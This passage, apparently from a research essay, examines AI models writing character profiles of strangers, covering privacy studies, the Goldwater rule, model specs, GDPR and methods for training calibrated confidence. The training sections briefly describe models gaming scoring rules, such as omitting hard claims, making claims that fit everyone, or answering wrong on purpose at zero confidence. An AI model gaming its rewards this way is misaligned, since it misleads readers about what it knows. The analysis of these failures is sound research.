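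Heavy hedging may also make people less willing to use a system, as Kim's participants were after seeing first-person hedges on half its answers. Writers also find precise hedges tiresome. A former intelligence analyst writes in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they wrote or edited used the ICD 203 scale.

These are good reasons to hedge selectively. The improvement in Steyvers's experiment came from matching the wording to the model's confidence, which included writing "I am sure" when that confidence was high. In Doyle's profile, "reads German" needs no hedge, but a claim about how patient she is in other settings does.

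Readers often ignore links and pop-ups, but they respond to doubt expressed in the answer itself. Caveats should still be short. Longer explanations made readers in Steyvers's study more confident but no better at judging which answers were right. A page of methodological warnings might have the same effect by making a profile look thorough. One or two sentences about the evidence can cover the whole profile, with hedges only on the claims that need them.

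## What users accept and what professional, company and legal rules ask

A good hedge helps the reader judge how far to trust a claim, but it doesn't help a subject who would rather the model hadn't made it. No study covered here examines how people like Karen Doyle feel about strangers requesting profiles of them. The nearest evidence is about what models infer from people's private chats.

### Inferences about oneself

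Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, asked 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to rate inferences from their own conversations. The researchers' software extracted facts from a user's messages, then inferred things the user had not stated. For example, it might infer a continuing health problem from a request for help with a sick note. Each participant picked one inference from each of six categories, such as relationships, goals and psychological traits, and the software added the most sensitive of the rest in each. Participants rated 215 inferences in all, on scales from 1 to 5.

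The 18 participants were mostly comfortable with the inferences, with an average comfort rating of 4.0, though 14 were uncomfortable with at least one. They rated 77 per cent of the inferences 4 or 5 for accuracy.

Participants were uncomfortable far more often with inferences they considered inaccurate. They were uncomfortable with 22 of about 34 such inferences (roughly 65 per cent), compared with 15 of the 166 they considered accurate (9 per cent). One participant had pasted in a job description, and the software attributed a detail in it to the participant. Another had asked for something once, and the software recorded it as a habit.

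The effect of sensitivity is harder to assess. Inferences that participants rated both intrusive and surprising had an average comfort rating of 1.7, compared with 3.2 for those rated intrusive but unsurprising. But calling an inference intrusive is nearly the same as saying it makes you uncomfortable, so the two ratings partly measure the same thing. When participants explained why an accurate inference went too far, only five mentioned sensitive content, while twelve objected that the inference concerned a part of their life they didn't use ChatGPT for.

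Comfort with the possible uses differed most by recipient. Average comfort was 3.75 if the company running the chatbot used an inference to improve conversations, 2.58 if advertisers used it, and 2.34 if outside tools used it to act on the person's behalf. So whether people minded an inference being made seems to have depended most on its accuracy, and whether they minded its use seems to have depended most on control over who receives it. But the study paired each recipient with one use, so the effect of the recipient can't be separated from the effect of the purpose.

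Someone who asks a chatbot about Doyle is also an outsider she didn't choose, so Doyle would probably be less comfortable with that person than these participants were with the chatbot itself. That is an extrapolation from 18 mostly young people who knew AI well, none of whom rated a landlord or an employer as a recipient. Their accuracy ratings may also be unreliable, since Forer's students approved of a sketch that was the same for everyone.

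In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026), three paid annotators read other people's chats and judged whether the attributes extracted by Llama-3.3-70B, an older open model, made sense. The 1,983 attributes covered 77 users, of whom 47 were real and the rest came from synthetic test collections. The annotators doubted or rejected 1,225 attributes, or 62 per cent. That figure presumably counts any attribute that at least one annotator flagged. The annotators agreed with one another only modestly (0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

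GPT-5.4 then classified the reasons for the flags. In 54 per cent of the flagged cases, the model had inferred a stable trait from narrow evidence, for example by concluding from one translation request that the user "is learning French". In another 16 per cent, it had mistaken the content of a task for a fact about the user, for example by attributing to the user the five years of marketing experience in a fictional cover letter.

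The two studies' percentages aren't directly comparable because the studies used different software and measured different things. A user knows whether she is learning French, while an annotator can judge only whether one translation request supports that claim. Like the annotator, a reader of a profile of Doyle can judge only whether the evidence supports its claims.

### The Goldwater rule

Psychiatrists faced the problem of describing strangers long before chatbots existed. In 1964 the magazine *Fact* asked 12,356 of them whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, was psychologically fit for office. Kroll and Pouncey (2016), in *The Ethics of APA's Goldwater Rule*, report that 2,417 replied. Of these, 1,189 called him unfit, 657 called him fit, and 571 said they did not know enough about him. *Fact* announced on its cover that 1,189 psychiatrists considered him unfit,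 which was about half of those who replied and a tenth of those asked. Psychiatrists who felt they knew too little about him may well not have replied. The published comments included "paranoid" and "dangerous lunatic".

In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association (APA) adopted the Goldwater rule. Psychiatrists may explain psychiatric issues in general, but it is unethical for them to offer a professional opinion on a public figure unless they have examined the person and have proper authorization. *APA Remains Committed to Supporting Goldwater Rule* gives three reasons: evaluation requires consent, an opinion without an examination departs from established methods, and such opinions can stigmatize people with mental illness. It applies the consent requirement to comments on behaviour as well as diagnoses, so an opinion that names no disorder would still need consent.

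Kroll and Pouncey object to the Goldwater Rule because psychiatrists often give opinions without examining the person. They diagnose from records for insurers, testify in malpractice cases about patients they never met, and write about historical figures. Interviews can also mislead, because patients manage the impression they make. Kroll and Pouncey add that the rule prohibits careful commentary along with careless commentary, which may keep the public from learning that a leader is dangerous. Lilienfeld, Miller and Lynam (2017), in *The Goldwater Rule*, agree that the rule is outdated and argue that suitable experts may sometimes have a "duty to inform", with appropriate caveats. Psychologists have no comparable rule.

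These objections are persuasive about evidence in general, but they give little support to a profile of Doyle. The records that Kroll and Pouncey defend often come from several people, so a careful researcher can check them against each other, which isn't possible with forty posts from one blog. A duty to inform is also much easier to defend when the subject is a future president than when the subject is a bridge inspector.

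The psychiatrist Richard Friedman suggested a way to work around the rule. A colleague asked about a politician in a scandal could describe narcissistic personality in general and add that this was not a reference to the politician. Readers would surely make the connection anyway. Similarly, a model that declined to describe Doyle and then said that engineers tend to be reserved would have described her by implication.

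The rule's most useful feature is that it requires both an examination and authorization. Even a psychiatrist who has examined a senator thoroughly and is certain of the diagnosis may not announce it without permission.

### Company documents

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized it around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Under new guidance on using memories and earlier conversations, a model should adapt to this context without overgeneralizing from it or giving away private information, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). The Spec warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really'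 wants".

Most of this concerns the user, who is present and can object. For other people, OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* states that the company trains its models to refuse some requests for personal or sensitive details, "even if publicly available". Whatever requests that training covers, it did not stop ChatGPT from writing eight pages about Jemima Kelly in 2025. KIberblick's *OpenAI's Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI concedes its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

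In its constitution, the corresponding document for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to be "calibrated", conveying neither more nor less confidence than it has. The constitution also lists privacy among the values to weigh when a request could cause harm. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's emphasis on rules.

A model that followed all this guidance would not overstate its confidence that Doyle is patient. But the guidance doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be before a model describes a stranger's character at all, or whether it matters that the person asking is Doyle's landlord.

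### Accuracy in European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organizations to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. They must take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that are inaccurate for the purpose they are used for, and people can demand corrections. This requirement clearly applies to a profile that says Doyle works for the county when she left last spring.

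The accuracy requirement in data protection law also applies to opinions, though to a lesser extent. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam and asked to see his script. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, under the law that preceded the GDPR, that both his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. That did not entitle him to correct his wrong answers, because the script was supposed to record what he knew on the day. The court said the data would be inaccurate if, for example, another candidate's script had been attributed to him by mistake, or the comments did not record what the examiner thought.

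Applied to profiles, this reasoning would clearly cover a profile of Karen Doyle that wrongly included posts by a different Karen Doyle. She would find it easier to challenge "She is impatient", stored as a fact, than "The model puts the chance that she is patient elsewhere at 45–55 per cent", because being patient wouldn't show that the record misstates the estimate. The law therefore gives companies some reason to keep hedges and sources attached to the claims they store. It is less clear how regulators will treat text that a chatbot generates afresh each time, and the complaint about ChatGPT's false murder story is still pending.

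A company needs a legal ground for using someone's data, even if the profile it builds is accurate. Stricter conditions apply to subjects such as health, religion and sexual orientation, including when the information is inferred. In a Lithuanian case in 2022, the Court of Justice held that publishing the name of an official's partner can reveal sexual orientation indirectly, and that the stricter conditions then apply.

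### Three positions

A developer who has to choose one policy for all requests to describe a person could have the model decline to characterize individuals. The best argument for this policy is that the subject isn't there to object, the evidence is usually limited, and a model can rarely verify who is asking or why. A widely used model could also repeat the same misreading about thousands of people, whereas a single psychiatrist with poor judgment harms a few. The main drawback is that readers still form opinions when a model declines. They look at the page themselves, and a lone stranger judges personality from a page only slightly better than chance.

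Another option is to *restate* only what the person has written about themselves, with links. Readers can check every claim, and the model adds no stereotypes or inventions. But someone still has to choose which statements to include, and a list of ten angry quotations characterizes the contractor as effectively as the word "combative". Restating also preserves every distortion in what he chose to publish, and readers tend to correct too little for these.

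The remaining policy is to *estimate*, which means answering in full with calibrated confidence. It gives the reader the most information, and it is the only one of the three that can correct for selection, for instance by giving roughly even odds that Doyle is patient outside work. But it requires a model that is calibrated about people, and the little direct evidence on confidence in personality judgments, from GPT-4, is discouraging.

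Each policy suits some requests and fails badly on others.

When a writer asks about her own essays, the model has little reason to decline, because she is the subject. Restating the essays tells her what she already knows. Estimating is best, particularly if the model first answers a narrower question, how the essays make their author come across. Answering that requires much less knowledge of her life, because it depends on the text and its readers. The model can then say separately what it would guess about her in general, and how sure it is.

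A user who says she wrote the essays may accept a flattering description that fits everyone, so the model should prefer claims that she could find to be wrong. She may also not be the author, since anyone can paste in Doyle's posts and write "I wrote these". The model should therefore not volunteer guesses about the author's health or sexuality on the strength of that claim alone. Asking before offering such guesses takes little effort, and it also spares a real author an unwelcome surprise.

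Estimating works worst when an employer asks about an applicant, even if the model is perfectly calibrated. Suppose the model gives each of 100 applicants a 60 per cent chance of being less patient than average, and the employer rejects them all. Forty of them are at least as patient as average, compared with fifty if the employer had rejected 100 people at random. The employer gains a little, but forty applicants are rejected for a trait they don't have. They probably never see the profile, and the employer could have asked their referees instead.

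Restating what an applicant wrote works better, provided that the model includes only facts relevant to the job. Even if an applicant has posted about her pregnancy, passing that on would invite discrimination. Models may need help selecting relevant facts. Zhang and colleagues' annotators each considered about 20 per cent of a user's attributes relevant to a new request, while five models chose 40 to 60 per cent. A reasonable answer would list the applicant's stated experience and qualifications with dates and links, decline to assess her character, and suggest interview questions. Employers can read the blog themselves, but a model's assessment of her character would look more authoritative than their own impression without being based on better evidence.

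**A scholar asks about a dead author.** The GDPR does not cover the dead, though national laws may, and a guess can't harm a dead author's livelihood. Declining to answer would rule out an ordinary part of biography. Restating what the author wrote would leave their self-presentation unchallenged, though biographers often want to examine it. Estimating is the best policy, especially where the scholar can compare letters, diaries and other people's accounts.

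In this case, the model risks repeating the author's reputation. If it has read many critics who call a poet melancholy, it can find melancholy in any poem. The scholar could ask it for a description based on the name alone and compare that with one based on the letters, as in the no-text test. Some restraint is still appropriate for the recently dead, because guessing that someone had a hereditary illness implies that their living children may have it too.

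### When an accurate answer intrudes

The best policy depends on who is asking, so no single confidence threshold can determine whether a model should answer. Better calibration would remove some of the harm from intrusive profiles, but not all of it, because accurate inferences can also make people uncomfortable. Monteiro and colleagues found that inaccurate inferences were much more likely than accurate ones to do so, but 15 of the 37 uncomfortable inferences in those two groups were accurate. One participant felt that an inference from legal records about gender identity was a violation, and another did not want others to know about unpublished research. More accurate models would expose more people like these, even though they would make fewer mistakes about them.

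Hedging a sensitive guess doesn't make it harmless. An employer who is told "There is a 60 per cent chance that this applicant has a chronic illness" has a reason to look for signs of one, even if the estimate is perfectly calibrated. The model therefore has to decide whether the user should be given an answer to that question before it works out how confident the answer should be.

To protect applicants who are ill, the model also has to decline to comment on the health of those who seem well. If it told employers "no sign of illness" about most applicants and declined to comment only when the posts suggested an illness, employers would soon learn to treat a refusal as a yes, just as Milgrom's buyers assume the worst about whatever the salesman leaves out.

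## How calibrated hedging about people can be trained and tested

Even when it is reasonable for a model to answer a question about someone, it has to attach the right confidence to each claim. Developers can train models to do this, but the models will hedge badly if the method for scoring profiles is poor.

### Scoring a profile

Suppose a model writes a profile of Karen Doyle that contains 100 claims. Sixty of them restate facts from her posts, and 95 per cent of these are true. The other forty are inferences about her character, and half of these are true. That makes 57 + 20 = 77 true claims. The table compares three ways of stating confidence in the 100 claims.

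| Stated confidence | Calibrated? | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for every claim | No | 0.194 |
| 77% for every claim | Yes | 0.177 |
| 95% for facts, 50% for inferences | Yes | 0.1285 |

The penalty for a claim made at 90 per cent is 0.01 if true and 0.81 if false, so the average in the first row is (77 × 0.01 + 23 × 0.81) ÷ 100 = 0.194.

Lowering every figure from 90 to 77 per cent makes the profile perfectly calibrated but improves the score by only 0.017. Giving the facts and the inferences separate figures improves it by another 0.049 and helps the reader more. At 77 per cent throughout, "Doyle reads German" and "Doyle is patient at home" look equally doubtful. With separate figures, the reader can rely on the sixty facts, expecting about three to be wrong, and treat the inferences as open questions.

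So uniform hedging can be perfectly calibrated and still give the reader very little information. A developer who measures only calibration error would miss this, because the error is zero in both of the last two rows.

The Brier score does reflect the difference, and so does *discrimination*, the measure Steyvers and colleagues used. Discrimination is how often a randomly chosen true claim gets more confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. It is 50 per cent when confidence is uniform and 80 per cent for the last row of the table.

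### Confidence that follows the evidence

A model's confidence should also change with the evidence. If someone removes the posts in which Doyle answers hostile comments, the model should become less sure that she is patient, but removing ten posts about rust should make almost no difference. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (October 2026), Li, Shung and Stadie presented a training method for this called SuffiCE. They tested it on medical diagnosis and question answering, not on judgments of people's character.

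The method starts by building several *evidence states* for each problem, which are different subsets of the evidence a model might have. For a hospital patient, one state might contain only the medical history, another the history and an X-ray, and another the whole file. A model then answers the question ten times in each state, and the share of correct answers is its success rate for that state.

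Next, the researchers show the same evidence to a second copy of the model. They ask it only whether the evidence is enough, with two possible replies, A for answering now and S for seeking more information. Its confidence is the probability it assigns to A, divided by the total probability it assigns to A and S. Training adjusts this copy to minimize the following loss, where s is the success rate and c is the confidence:

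Loss = −s × log(c) − (1 − s) × log(1 − c)

If the model answers correctly 20 per cent of the time, a confidence of 0.9 gives an average log loss of 1.86. A confidence of 0.2 gives 0.50, the lowest possible loss for that success rate. The model's confidence should match how often it is right rather than how much of the person's writing it has, because it can sometimes answer well from a little writing and badly from a lot.

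Li and colleagues set two criteria for success. The first is ordinary calibration, which requires confidence to match the success rate. The second is *evidence sensitivity*, which requires confidence to rise or fall by as much as the success rate does when the evidence changes.

A model's confidence can match its average success rate without following changes in its evidence. Suppose it diagnoses a patient correctly 20 per cent of the time from the history alone and 80 per cent from the whole file. If it reports 50 per cent confidence in both states, it is right on average but doesn't help a doctor decide whether to order more tests. Li and colleagues prove that the squared error of a model's confidence is the sum of the error from misjudging a problem's average success rate and the error from failing to follow changes between evidence states. In this example the first is zero and the second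 is 0.3² = 0.09.

On MIMIC, a collection of real emergency admissions for four abdominal diseases, SuffiCE reduced Kimi K2.6's Brier score from 0.219 to 0.105. (These scores compare confidence with success rates instead of single outcomes, so they aren't comparable with those in the table above.) A standard formula that only rescales the original confidence achieves most of this improvement, reducing the score to 0.124. But rescaling can't change which cases the model is surer about, so it leaves discrimination at 69 per cent, while SuffiCE raises it to 84 per cent. SuffiCE also did better than the alternatives on all three datasets and with all four models.

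One test question asks whom the first convert to the most common religion in Southeast Asia appointed as arbitrator. Answering it takes three paragraphs, which establish that the religion is Islam, that the convert was Ali, and that Ali appointed Abu Musa Ashaari. When the model had only the first two paragraphs for questions of this type, its average confidence before training was 0.71, although it was right only 6 per cent of the time. Training reduced this confidence to 0.16. Before training, the model became more confident with every relevant paragraph, whether or not the paragraph settled the question, much as people become more confident in their judgment of someone when they know more irrelevant details about them.

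When Li and colleagues trained one model on complete evidence only, its confidence followed changes in the evidence less closely on all three datasets than when they trained it for the same number of steps on varied evidence states. They also found that, before training, one model was overconfident on every dataset and two were underconfident on every dataset, so a general instruction to be more cautious would have made those two worse.

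The method would be harder to apply to Doyle. A patient's file usually leads to a diagnosis that doctors accept as correct, and the complete file contains most of the evidence for it. No accepted answer exists for how patient Doyle is, and even her complete blog contains almost no evidence about her life at home. Removing posts at random would teach a model how much information is lost when the blog gets shorter, but not what the blog never included. Training on people would therefore need evidence states that contain different kinds of writing, plus outside information about each author. Agreement between a model's repeated answers can't replace this information, because it measures reliability rather than validity.

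### Rewards for well-placed confidence

SuffiCE adjusts a model's confidence without changing its answers. Other methods train both together using *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned the most reward. For questions with a known answer, the reward is usually 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lucky guess therefore earns the same reward as a well-founded answer, and admitting ignorance earns none.

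Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from this reward. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and "correct" is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

Reward = correct − (q − correct)²

A right answer given with 90 per cent confidence scores 0.99. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90 per cent confidence and −0.01 at 10 per cent.

With the penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving answers it knows to be wrong and stating zero confidence in them. The combined reward prevents this. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), which equals p². The answer most likely to be right therefore has the highest expected reward.

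This doesn't work with every *proper scoring rule*, meaning a rule under which stating the true probability gives the best expected score. The Brier score and the logarithm that SuffiCE uses are both proper. The penalty for a confident mistake also has to be bounded, or the model may do better by being wrong on purpose. If Damani and colleagues had used a logarithmic penalty, which has no bound, an answer with an even chance of being right would have earned 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would have earned 0.

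The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions from which they had removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. With the usual reward, the model answered 63.0 per cent of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 0.37. The Brier penalty reduced calibration error to 0.03, with accuracy at 62.1 per cent. Telling the conventionally trained model to reason about its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only to 0.34.

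On six other datasets, the new method's calibration error was 0.21, much lower than the 0.46 from the usual reward but still large. Judging someone's character differs more from answering trivia questions than one set of trivia questions differs from another, so a model trained only on such questions may well be at least this badly calibrated about Doyle.

The trained model also sometimes gave mutually exclusive answers confidences that added up to more than 100 per cent. For Doyle, one run might give a 70 per cent chance that she is more patient than average, and another a 60 per cent chance that she is less patient. A developer can check profiles for such contradictions without knowing anything about the subject.

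### Calibrating a whole text

A trivia answer needs only one confidence figure, but a profile contains many claims that deserve different levels of confidence. Band, Li and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* using Llama 2 7B, a small and now old model. They defined a text as calibrated if it enables readers to make calibrated forecasts about related questions.

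In the first of two training steps, the small model wrote many paragraphs on the same topic, and a stronger model summarized them, turning the frequency of each claim into a statement of confidence. If nine paragraphs in ten named the same band, the summary would express about 90 per cent confidence in that band. The researchers then trained the small model to write such summaries itself. Confidence learned this way reflects only how consistently the model repeats itself. In the second step, a simulated reader used the model's text to forecast the answer to a question, and the model's reward increased with the probability the reader gave to the correct answer.

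Band and colleagues then had the model write biographies of 500 people from Wikipedia, a task it had not been trained on. It was more accurate and better calibrated than models they had trained only to be accurate. But they removed subjective claims before scoring, so a claim like "Doyle is patient" would probably not have been scored. They also attribute part of the gain in accuracy to the model making less precise claims. For example, "Doyle has worked in engineering for many years" is more likely to be true than "Doyle has worked for the county for eleven years", but less useful.

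Later methods attach a number to each statement. In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models to put a confidence score from 0 to 10 after every sentence. They had each model score both its own writing and a fixed text that was the same for all models. The fixed text gives a fairer comparison, because a model scoring its own writing can look better calibrated by choosing easier claims.

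Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, had a model list its claims with a confidence score for each before writing the final text. When they rewarded accuracy and the Brier score together, about 95 per cent of the confidence scores ended up above 0.9. Training had made more of the claims true, so the model could easily earn reward by giving every claim high confidence. Damani's combined reward had worked for single answers, but with many claims in one text, the differences in reward depended mostly on which claims the model made and hardly at all on how well it judged their likelihood of being true.

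Liu and Wang therefore trained the two skills separately. They first showed the model pairs of texts with the same claims but different confidence scores, and trained it to prefer the better scores. They then trained it to make more accurate claims, without directly adjusting its confidence.

On biographies, this raised the share of true claims from 46 to 66 per cent, but the model's confidence did not improve. Compared with the original model, calibration error rose from 0.12 to 0.19 and discrimination went from 69 to 68 per cent. Liu and Wang explain that the original model looked well calibrated because it was often wrong and gave uniformly low confidence. That can't explain its discrimination, which would be 50 per cent if its confidence were uniform. A second model did better, and its discrimination on biographies rose from 51 to 67 per cent. These were checkable facts about people with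 Wikipedia pages, so claims about the character of an unknown bridge inspector are probably harder.

### Stated confidence and token probabilities

Liu and Wang calculated their original model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to each *token*, a word or part of a word, as it wrote, rather than having the model state its confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, March 2026) compared calculated and stated confidence. Four models, including GPT-4o, answered 1,000 multiple-choice trivia questions, then rated their confidence in each answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

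This stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.16 to 0.27, depending on the model. Confidence derived from token probabilities had an error of 0.03 to 0.11 after the researchers rescaled those probabilities using another 1,000 questions with known answers. Without rescaling, the token probabilities were worse calibrated than stated confidence in three of the four models. A similar correction reduced the error of stated confidence to about 0.03 or less.

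Poor calibration is therefore easy to fix with enough questions whose answers are known. The difference in discrimination is more lasting. Discrimination was 53 to 60 per cent for stated confidence and 63 to 75 per cent for token probabilities, and no rescaling that preserves the order of the scores can improve these figures. All four models had to answer without reasoning first, so the gap may differ for models that reason.

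A model's stated confidence can also change for irrelevant reasons. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, told three older models to answer questions as people of a given race, gender, age or level of expertise. The models' stated confidence followed stereotypes about these people, although their accuracy stayed about the same.

Asking a model for its confidence separately from its answer improved calibration on hard questions. GPT-4o's calibration error on expert-level chemistry fell from 0.49 to 0.16. But on college biology, which was easy for Llama 3, the same method raised that model's error from 0.01 to 0.17. A developer should therefore test the method on questions about people before adopting it.

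These results suggest reading a model's confidence in a profile's claims from its token probabilities. A system could take each claim in a draft, such as "Doyle's colleagues would rate her as more patient than the average inspector", and ask the model whether it is true, allowing only "yes" or "no" as a reply. It could then rescale the probability of "yes" using colleagues' ratings of other authors, and express the result as a hedge in the profile. No study covered here has tested this on claims about people's character.

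### A proposed test for profiles

None of these studies tests hedges about people's character against outside evidence. The following test is a proposal, and its example results are invented.

Researchers would recruit several hundred people who write in public and agree to let a model profile them. Each person would share as much of their other writing as possible, such as drafts, work emails and private messages, with other people's words removed. They would also fill in personality questionnaires and name a few colleagues, friends and relatives willing to rate them. As in the earlier studies of volunteers, guarded writers would be under-represented. Researchers could record how many people refuse but could not fully correct for this bias.

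**Different selections from the same author.** The model would profile each author several times, from differently chosen posts, with no memory of the earlier profiles. One claim might be that the author's colleagues rate them as more patient than the typical participant, which is true of about half the authors by definition. The results might look like this:

| Posts the model sees | Average probability it gives | Authors for whom the claim is true |
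|---|---|---|
| A random sample of the author's public posts | 54% | 50% |
| Five posts the author would show an employer | 71% | 50% |
| Five posts a critic picked to make the author look bad | 28% | 50% |

The last column is the same in every row because the authors are the same. The 21 excess points in the second row therefore show that the model gave too much credit to posts the authors had picked. In half the runs, researchers would tell the model how the posts were chosen. If the excess disappeared only in those runs, the model could correct for selection but would not do so unless told about it.

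Researchers can use the same design to test caveats. For example, they can check "These posts probably make her look more patient than she usually is in writing" against the author's other writing. The training methods described above all concern the confidence of an answer or claim, and none teaches a model to name the direction of a bias.

**Claims scored one by one.** Researchers would split each profile into single claims, keep every hedge with its claim, and convert the hedge into a probability using a scale that the model had received in advance. They would then check each claim against the evidence that suits it:

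- Withheld posts from the same blog show whether the model has described the author's public writing correctly. If it wrote that Doyle answers hostile comments politely, she should do so in the comments it has not seen.
- Emails and private messages show whether the model has mistaken a professional manner for a general one.
- Questionnaires show whether a claim about character matches the author's own view.
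- Ratings by people who know the author help to reveal where that view is flattering, and whether a trait appears only in some settings. If Doyle's colleagues find her patient and her relatives don't, "patient at work" is a better claim than "patient".

In addition to writing its own profile, every model would have to give a probability for each claim on a fixed list. This would detect models that score well only because they leave out difficult claims.

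**Authors who defy stereotypes.** The researchers would recruit extra authors who don't fit the stereotype of their occupation, such as gregarious engineers. A model that infers character from occupation will be confidently wrong about them. MirageBench includes invented people of this kind, but real authors would show whether the model uses the evidence in ordinary writing. The main calibration score should exclude these extra authors because it needs a realistic mix of people. Researchers could also change only the author's name, say from Karen to Kevin, and check whether claims about character become more or less confident.

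For a no-text baseline, the model would estimate the same probabilities from the author's occupation, age group and type of blog, without any posts. If its Brier score is as good as it was with the posts, the posts did not measurably improve its estimates.

Even an excellent model may do only slightly better than giving everyone a probability of 50 per cent, which has a Brier score of 0.25. With bell curves as before and the correlation of 0.3 typical of Facebook posts, the best possible score for "more extraverted than average" is about 0.236. Researchers would need nearly 500 authors to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting so small a difference for one trait. At a correlation of 0.7, the best possible score would be about 0.17, and a few dozen authors would be enough. Several profiles of the same author can't replace additional authors, because the truth about that author is the same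 each time.

### Failures and possible remedies

A model may learn to hedge everything at about the same level. Even a score that exposes this, such as the Brier score, may not fix it, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only outputs the model already produces. If a model gives 90 per cent confidence in every attempt, training has no better figure to reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* recommends first training the model on examples with a wider range of confidence levels. *CALIBER* (2026) describes a similar collapse, in which the model's estimates of its chances of success, made before it starts reasoning, shrink to a handful of values early in training and never recover. Its remedy is to train those estimates first and add the other rewards later.

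Models can also learn to leave out claims that are hard to get right. Liu and Wang's reward for accuracy gives 1 point for a true claim and subtracts 0.6 points for every claim, so making a claim raises the expected score only if the claim is more than 60 per cent likely to be true. There is a roughly even chance that Doyle is as patient elsewhere as she is on her blog, so a model trained with this reward would leave that possibility out of her profile, though a reader might want to know that the question is open.

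A possible remedy is to score every omitted claim on the fixed list as if the model had stated the base rate. If half of all authors are more patient than the typical participant, omitting that claim would score 0.25. A model whose evidence justifies a probability of 70 per cent would score 0.21 on average by including it. The model would then gain nothing by omitting a claim when it has useful evidence. The list should exclude guesses about matters such as health, because training would otherwise reward the model for making them. No study covered here has tested this remedy on profiles.

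A model can also score well by making claims that fit almost everyone, like the ones Forer's students accepted. Comparing each claim's score with the no-text baseline removes this advantage, because the baseline gets such claims right too.

A model that learns only base rates may be well calibrated and still make the same predictions about Doyle as about any other bridge inspector. The no-text baseline detects this. The best remedy is probably to train on many authors who have the same occupation but differ in character, so that the model can't use occupation to tell them apart. This can work only if their posts contain relevant evidence. When they don't, the model should give the base rate.

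Traits with no agreed truth are the hardest problem. Doyle may consider herself patient while her brother disagrees and her colleagues are split. Naming the judge and the setting helps, because "most of her colleagues would call her patient" can be true whatever her brother thinks. But the choice of judge then determines what the model learns. If developers train it on self-ratings, it will learn to predict how people describe themselves, including any ways they flatter themselves.

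A scoring rule compares a stated probability with an outcome, so it can't score the probability that Doyle is patient when the people who know her disagree and her behaviour doesn't settle the question. No remedy for this is known. A model could still learn to predict what her brother and her colleagues would each say about her, and a profile could report that they would probably disagree.
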